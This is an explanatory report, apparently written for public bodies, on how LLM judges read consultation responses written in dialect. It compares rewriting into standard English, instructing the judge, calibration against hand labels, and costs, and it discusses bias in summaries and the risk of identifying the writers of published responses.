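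To reduce the risk, the team can store dialect labels apart from names, use them only to check accuracy, and delete them afterwards. It should also keep them out of the judge's prompt, since naming a dialect can increase bias. Leaving them out doesn't affect calibration, which takes place after the judge has finished. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when three small open models summarised Americans' life stories. Telling the models that the speaker was a Black man made all three less likely to list personal growth or self-awareness among the speaker's values.

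### Separate thresholds and human review

Some judges give each response a score, and the team chooses the score at which a response counts as opposed. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) describes two common ways to set this threshold: making the labels as accurate as possible, or making the total match the share people found in a labelled sample. A team could do either separately for each dialect slice.

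In the invented consultation, suppose that a lower threshold for dialect responses raises sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.85 and cuts specificity from 0.95 to 0.775. The judge's figure for opposition is now the correct 60%, because the 90 opponents it misses are offset by 90 other people it wrongly counts as opponents. Before the change it missed 180 and wrongly counted 20, so the number of individual mistakes has fallen only from 200 to 180. The body would also have to explain why it applied different rules to people depending on how they write.

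The other use for scores is to send uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the judge's scores identify those cases, and the scores from the model behind the transport department's tool did not.

Fair rules for handling uncertainty can also affect groups very differently. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) covers conformal prediction, a technique that lists possible answers for each case, with enough answers to include the right one at a chosen rate. In one experiment with short biographies and a target of 90%, a single rule included the right answer for 90.9% of women and 88.2% of men. Separate rules brought both groups to about 90%, but the share of cases with only one answer listed fell from 60% to 29% for men and rose from 62% to 65% for women.

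If a consultation sent every case with more than one possible answer to a person, and the pattern were similar, people would review 71% of one group's responses and 35% of the other's. That may be a good use of time if the reviewers know the dialect. Otherwise, dialect writers' responses would be handled more slowly and understood no better. The reviewed responses also cannot serve as the calibration sample, because they are the hardest cases and would lead to an underestimate of the judge's accuracy.

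### What a corrected total leaves unchanged

After the correction, the figure for dialect writers is 60%, but the labels on their responses have not changed. The judge has still missed 180 opponents, so an official who opens the file of objections will not find their responses there. The correction cannot identify them, since it shows only how many are missing.

A total can be correct even when many of the individual labels are wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a small model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, the same share as the human labellers. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, but the two kinds of mistake happened to cancel out. A public body that uses labels to decide which responses to read, quote or answer therefore has to check the individual labels.

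Calibration also needs a figure to correct. If the list of themes leaves out a point that only dialect writers made, the judge produces no count for the formula to adjust. Calibration can't correct for a point missing from a written summary either.

#### Whose views reach the summary

There is good evidence that summaries represent some people less well than others, but most of it is about unusual opinions rather than dialect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most people's. 18 models summarised the opinions, and a model trained on human ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

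People who saw themselves as a minority scored lower with every model. The gap was around 0.02 on AI and reached 0.08 on tariffs, about the difference between the best and worst models in the study's main ranking. When the researchers picked people at random in place of the minority, the gap was only 0.001–0.002, so the size of the group does not explain the minority's lower scores.

Part of the gap may be reasonable. A short summary has to leave something out, and it should usually keep the more common views. Many of the self-described minority also wrote hesitantly, and "I'm not sure" is hard to represent. The scoring model matched people's ratings better than general-purpose LLMs did, but the correlation was only about 0.48. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these less well too, though the people who wrote them overlapped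 with the self-described minority by less than 10%. A dialect group could be affected in both ways if its members write tentatively and raise problems that nobody else has.

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used five models to summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the study measured how closely the reconstruction matched the original speech. The match was worse for speakers of less widely used languages, even when the models had worked from the Parliament's official English translations.

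This matters for normalisation because an official translation is a careful rewrite into a standard language, yet it did not remove the disadvantage. The researchers suspect the translations had already lost some of the content. Or their similarity measure may work less well for smaller languages, a limitation they acknowledge.

Most of the models' summaries also under-represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate, and telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix this. Summarising each speech and then combining the summaries greatly reduced the problem, but did not reliably reduce language bias. The order of responses matters in consultations too. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) found that changing the order in which dialect groups appeared altered how fairly summaries represented them, but not the quality of the writing. Shuffling the responses and comparing several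 summaries is an easy precaution.

Research on dialect itself is older and mostly concerns tweets. Keswani and Celis tested seven programs, none of them a modern LLM, that summarise by selecting tweets. Most chose a smaller share of AAE tweets than the collection contained. People can represent dialects more evenly. In *Analyzing the Dialect Diversity in Multi-document Summaries*, Olabisi, Hudson and colleagues (2022) gave volunteers equal numbers of tweets in AAE, Hispanic English and white English. The volunteers did not know the study was about dialect, but each variety made up between 29.5% and 37.4% of the tweets they selected.

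A summary that includes a group can still misrepresent it. In the study of life stories, one Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model summarised this as "hatred for white people". Counting how many Black speakers the summaries covered would not have revealed that mistake.

Overall similarity scores can miss omissions from a summary, just as they can miss lost facts in a rewrite. Cunningham and colleagues show this with an invented debate between three people. A summary that left out one of them entirely scored 0.71, higher than an accurate paraphrase at 0.62. When they scored each speaker separately, the incomplete summary fell to 0.51, below the paraphrase at 0.56.

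A consultation team can apply the same idea by hand. It takes a random sample of responses from each slice, and someone who knows the dialect lists the points each person made. They then check whether the draft summary includes each point and states it correctly. If the summary covers fewer of the dialect writers' points than of other people's, officials can add what is missing. They can also have the model summarise the dialect responses separately before combining the results. If the team does not know who writes in dialect, Olabisi and colleagues suggest grouping the responses by content, summarising each group and then merging the summaries. In their experiments, this generally produced better summaries without making them less diverse.

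## What each approach costs, and when rewriting first is still the better choice

The table compares the five approaches on a consultation whose themes officials have already agreed.

| Approach | What the judge reads | Content at risk | Model calls per response | Human labelling | Access to weights | Dialect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting first | The rewrite | Frequency, duration, certainty, attitude | 2 | A sample of rewrites to check | No | Only to rewrite selectively |
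| Instruction to ignore register | The original | Meaning the judge misreads; tone, if the prompt is too strict | 1 | A small test set | No | No |
| Training or steering | The original | Distinctions that the matched pairs treat as equal | 1 | Large for training, smaller for steering | Usually | To collect the pairs |
| Original beside the rewrite | Both versions, or each in turn | Mistakes common to both readings | 2 or 3 | Responses where the results differ | No | Only to rewrite selectively |
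| Calibration | Whatever the chosen set-up provides | Individual responses, which keep their wrong labels | 1 | 150 or more responses per dialect | No | Yes, for separate figures |

### The price of model calls

Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about four characters. Suppose 10,000 people each write about 150 words, or 200 tokens. For each response, the judge takes in those 200 tokens plus 1,500 tokens of themes and instructions, and produces 100 tokens. A rewriting call takes in 1,000 tokens and produces 200, and a checking call takes in 1,000 and produces 100.

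In Anthropic's *Pricing*, prices per million tokens range from $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output with Haiku 5.5 to $8 and $40 with Fable 5.2, with Sonnet 5.5 in between at $2 and $10.

| Set-up | Calls | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with an instruction | 10,000 | $2.20 | $44 | $176 |
| Rewrite, then judge | 20,000 | $4.20 | $84 | $336 |
| Rewrite, judge and check | 30,000 | $5.70 | $114 | $456 |

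OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs the same as Anthropic's Haiku, and GPT-6 Sol costs the same as Sonnet. Both companies halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait, which suits a consultation.

A real bill could be several times higher. Suppliers usually charge for a model's reasoning as output, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning per response would add $100 to each set of 10,000 Sonnet calls. A check that sends results back to the judge also adds calls. If it flagged 23% of results, as in the privacy-policy study, one more decision on each would bring the total to 32,300 calls. But a tool that has three models vote on themes already makes 30,000 judging calls. All three models can share one rewrite of each response, so rewriting adds a third to the calls instead of doubling them.

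Cost depends far more on the model than on the approach. Judging with Fable costs 80 times as much as judging with Haiku, while adding a rewrite and a check less than triples the cost. Fable's data retention terms may matter more to a public body than its price. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can arrange for it to keep nothing.

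### The price of people who know the dialect

The main expense is paying people. Prolific, the recruitment website that the Department for Transport used, recommends at least £9 an hour and adds a platform fee. That rate is low for work that requires knowledge most officials lack. Prolific also cites research suggesting that studies that pay poorly attract a narrower range of people, which is a particular problem when looking for varied speakers of a dialect.

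Public research bodies pay more. The Scottish Government's *Research* guidance on paying participants treats the real Living Wage as a minimum rather than a starting point. The Living Wage Foundation's *Real Living Wage Rates Increase to £13.45 in UK* sets the hourly rate for 2025–26 at £13.45, or £14.80 in London. *Paying research participants policy* (2026), from a UK research centre, sets £27.50 an hour for tasks such as reviewing documents. PIRU's *Payment, recognition and reward policy* (2026), from a policy research unit, offers public contributors £27.50 for attending training and £35 for involvement in research.

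At £27.50 an hour, the human work for the invented consultation, in which 1,000 of the 10,000 responses are in dialect, would cost roughly this much:

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read 1,670 responses to find 167 in dialect | 11 | £290 |
| Two people label those 167 | 11 | £310 |
| One person checks 1,000 rewrites | 17 | £460 |
| Two people label all 1,000 dialect responses | 67 | £1,830 |
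| Write, check and label 1,500 matched pairs | 200 | £5,500 |

The first row uses 23 seconds per response, the median time DSIT reports for reviewing Consult's themes in the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The other times are assumptions: two minutes for each person to label a response, one minute to check a rewrite and eight minutes for all the work on a matched pair. At £35 an hour, every figure rises by about a quarter.

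Finding dialect responses costs almost as much as labelling them, and the cost grows as the dialect gets rarer. If only 2% of responses were in dialect, finding 167 would take about 53 hours and cost nearly £1,500. Reviewers who are already reading the responses could mark dialect with a tick box, which would avoid most of that cost.

These sums are small compared with the cost of analysing a consultation by hand. DSIT puts that cost at up to £100,000, and its estimate of £20 million a year for around 500 consultations gives an average of £40,000. Finding and labelling a calibration sample would cost about 1.5% of that average, and a set of matched pairs about 14%. The pairs are better value if the body can reuse them, which is easier when the task is judging support than when it is assigning themes.

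Training itself costs little. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists fine-tuning of the older GPT-4.1 at $25 per million tokens. If the 3,000 texts (1,500 pairs) averaged 300 tokens each, including prompts, three training passes would cost about $68. However, OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so a body without an existing account would need another supplier or an open model. Another option is a design like LionGuard's, which works from vectors of the text. Turning all 10,000 responses into vectors with OpenAI's larger embedding model, at $0.13 per million tokens, would cost about 26 cents.

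Steering can use pairs that a model has translated, which avoids most of the £5,500. The body would still have to pay dialect speakers to check a sample and engineers to run an open model.

### Rewriting only the dialect responses

If respondents have said which dialect they use, the body can rewrite just the 1,000 dialect responses. That takes 11,000 calls and, with Sonnet, costs $48 instead of $84. If a model has to find the dialect responses first, the total rises to 21,000 calls, which is more than rewriting everything takes, but the cost is still only about $59 because detection calls are short.

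The better reason to rewrite only some responses is that it leaves most people's words unchanged. If rewriting changed the meaning of 2% of standard English responses, rewriting all 9,000 would distort 180 without helping the people who wrote them.

A faulty detector reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The detector described under calibration finds 800 of the 1,000 dialect responses and wrongly flags 450 responses in standard English. Rewriting those 450 costs about $2 and, at the same 2% rate, damages nine of them. The 200 dialect responses the detector misses are a bigger concern.

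In the invented consultation, 600 dialect writers oppose the plan, and a judge that reads their original words misses 180 of them. Suppose that rewriting all 600 responses would raise the judge's accuracy to its standard English level, so that it missed only 60. If the detector fails to flag 120 of the responses, the judge reads those in their original words and misses 36. It also misses 48 of the 480 that are rewritten, for a total of 84. The total might be somewhat lower, since the responses the detector fails to flag are probably the easiest to read.

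### When rewriting first is the better choice

Normalisation helps most clearly when the judge misreads a dialect that another model translates well. The Vietnamese study shows this can happen, since every translation system produced more acceptable results from normalised text. A body might need to keep a weak judge because it runs on the body's own computers or because officials have already tested it on earlier consultations.

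If neither reason applies, the stronger model can judge the dialect responses itself. Having Fable rewrite 1,000 of them for Haiku to judge costs about $16, while having Fable judge them directly costs about $18 and keeps the original words. Fable and Haiku may differ in how readily they apply the same theme, so using Fable for dialect responses and Haiku for the rest could treat the groups inconsistently. Using Sonnet for all 10,000 responses avoids that for $44. Rewriting is easier to justify when the model that rewrites cannot assign themes, as with the models that Ta and colleagues trained to produce standard Vietnamese, one of which began as a spelling corrector.

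Rewriting first is also a good choice for older software that accepts no instructions and that its owner may be unable to retrain. The Vietnamese sentiment model was one such tool, and its accuracy rose by more than 11 points after normalisation. Normalisation can also help software that groups responses by their wording, as the results on Greek proverbs suggest.

But a body that has a model able to rewrite responses could often use it to replace the old tool. The usual reason to keep the tool is to compare results with earlier years, and rewriting can spoil that comparison. If officials normalise this year's responses but not last year's, an apparent change in opinion may come from the rewriting. To find out, they would need to analyse at least one earlier consultation with and without normalisation.

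Rewriting is also fairly safe when the question is about a simple fact or position. A rewrite will nearly always keep a bus route number, and will usually keep whether somebody wants the route to stay. Losing "lah" or "kindly" does not affect a count of people who use route 42.

Some facts look simple but are expressed only through grammar. For example, a council might ask when people lost their bus service, and in the reply "They been cut the 42", only "been" indicates when. Positions can also depend on small words, such as the "if" in "I'm for it if they keep the stop". The team should therefore test the rewriting model on sentences that contain the fact the team needs.

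### Hiding who wrote a published response

Public bodies sometimes publish responses without names, but distinctive wording can still reveal the writer. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one unsigned text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of possible authors or writing samples. Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of about 15,000 private reviews of machine-learning papers and the right username for 31% of Reddit comments.

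Most residents are much harder to identify than those writers, because the models rely on other writing by the same person in their training data. Fable identified who wrote 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there. It identified who wrote only 14% of stories under 500 words. A local blogger or a councillor who posts constantly is therefore at much greater risk than someone whose only public writing is a two-line comment about a bus.

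The risk of identification grows when the reader already has a list of possible writers. Fable's accuracy on a sample of the private reviews rose from 55% to 76% when it was given a list of 3,672 possible reviewers. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports that models chose the right author of a scientific text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers under the same conditions. An employer reading responses about its own depot might have a list of only thirty names, though it would probably also need samples of its employees' writing.

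None of these studies tested dialect, but dialect can help narrow down who wrote a response. When Fable identified one journal reviewer, its explanation cited British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing alongside the reviewer's specialist knowledge. If only one family on a street writes Jamaican English, a neighbour could recognise their response without using a model.

Rewriting partly protects people from being identified by their writing style. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to make the author's style less identifiable while keeping the meaning. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying authors fell from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a separate set of private reviews. Rewriting gave less protection to authors who were very familiar to the model. Of 34 stories by such authors, Opus named the writers of 32 before rewriting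 and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

How well a rewrite hides the author's identity depends heavily on the instructions. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell if a news article was by a particular journalist, given up to 500 of that journalist's earlier articles. Its F1 score was 0.827 on the original articles and 0.762 after an ordinary paraphrase. When the model first listed the features that identified the author and then rewrote the article to remove them, the score fell to 0.561, close to guessing.

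Anonymity is a good reason to rewrite responses before publishing them, but a weak reason to rewrite them before analysis. A rewrite for anonymity should remove expression that could identify the writer, while a normaliser for analysis should preserve as much of the writer's expression as it can. One rewrite cannot serve both purposes well, so a body that wants to protect people needs a separate version for publication, and the judge can still read the original.

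Rewriting also leaves the facts in place, and these can identify someone even when the writing style doesn't. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent with web search partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists. After checking its matches by hand, they judged that it had correctly identified nine, though they could not be certain. Running the agent on an online profile cost $1–$4.

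In a small village, readers may be able to identify a mother who waits for the 42 after a late shift, whatever dialect her response is in. To protect her, an official has to remove or blur such details, for example by changing "the 42" to "a local bus", but this would make the response useless as evidence about the route. Publishing only the themes and totals is sometimes safer. If the body publishes a rewritten response, it should label the text as a paraphrase and, where possible, let the writer approve it.

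### When to leave the words alone

Normalisation is a poor choice when the decision depends on how often something happens, how long it has gone on, how sure people are or how strongly they feel. In a consultation on bus services, for example, the habitual "be" in "The 14 be late" means that the bus is regularly late, which a rewrite to "The 14 is late" would lose. Rewriting risks such losses for little gain if the model judging the responses already interprets the dialect accurately. Where it doesn't, the original should be kept beside the rewrite so that a reader may be able to recover the meaning.

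Responses that officials may quote also need their original wording. Councillors will assume that a resident chose the words in a quotation, so a normalised sentence in quotation marks misleads them even when its meaning is accurate. Officials can briefly explain unfamiliar grammar in brackets. If they use rewrites to find good quotations, they should copy the text from the original and bear in mind that rewriting may have affected which responses seem most eloquent.

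The remaining warning sign is that nobody who speaks the dialect can check the rewrites. One person could check all 1,000 for about £460, so money is seldom the obstacle. But if the dialect has few speakers, the body running the consultation may struggle to find one before it closes. Avoiding normalisation doesn't solve this problem, because the judge's reading of the originals would be just as hard to verify. An official who sees unfamiliar wording in an original can at least tell that something needs explaining.

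When the judge can barely read a dialect, an unchecked rewrite by a better model may still be an improvement, as long as it is labelled as unchecked in the report and the originals remain available for later correction.

### Approaches that work together

For a public body with a capable current model, the best starting point is to let the judge read the original responses, tell it which aspects of register to ignore and which content to record, and calibrate the results against hand labels. The instruction is meant to reduce undervaluing, and the labels are used to estimate how much misreading and undervaluing remain. In the invented consultation, this takes one model call per response and about £600 of human work.

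It makes sense to pay for hand labels before choosing an approach, because the same labels can test every approach. Once two people have labelled 167 dialect responses, a team can run the responses through an instruction, a rewrite and a joint prompt for a few dollars. It should choose the set-up using one part of the sample and measure error rates on another, because when the scores are close, the best set-up's score on the responses used to choose it will overstate its accuracy. A sample this small will reveal large differences between approaches but not reliably separate two that are a few points apart.

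Normalisation can also provide a second judgement to compare with the first. Judging all 10,000 originals, then rewriting the 1,000 dialect responses and judging the rewrites, takes 12,000 calls and costs about $52 with Sonnet. If the two judgements differed for 160 responses, a dialect speaker could settle them in just over five hours for about £150.

Calibration also works with rewriting if the labellers read the originals. The measured error rates then include mistakes by both the normaliser and the judge. If the labellers read only the rewrites, they will miss any changes the normaliser made to the meaning, and the judge will appear more accurate than it is.

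Other pairings work less well. A judge trained on real dialect gains little from a normaliser that removes dialect, and may do worse on the rewritten text, which is unlike its training data. Telling a model to ignore register altogether conflicts with asking it to report how strongly people feel.
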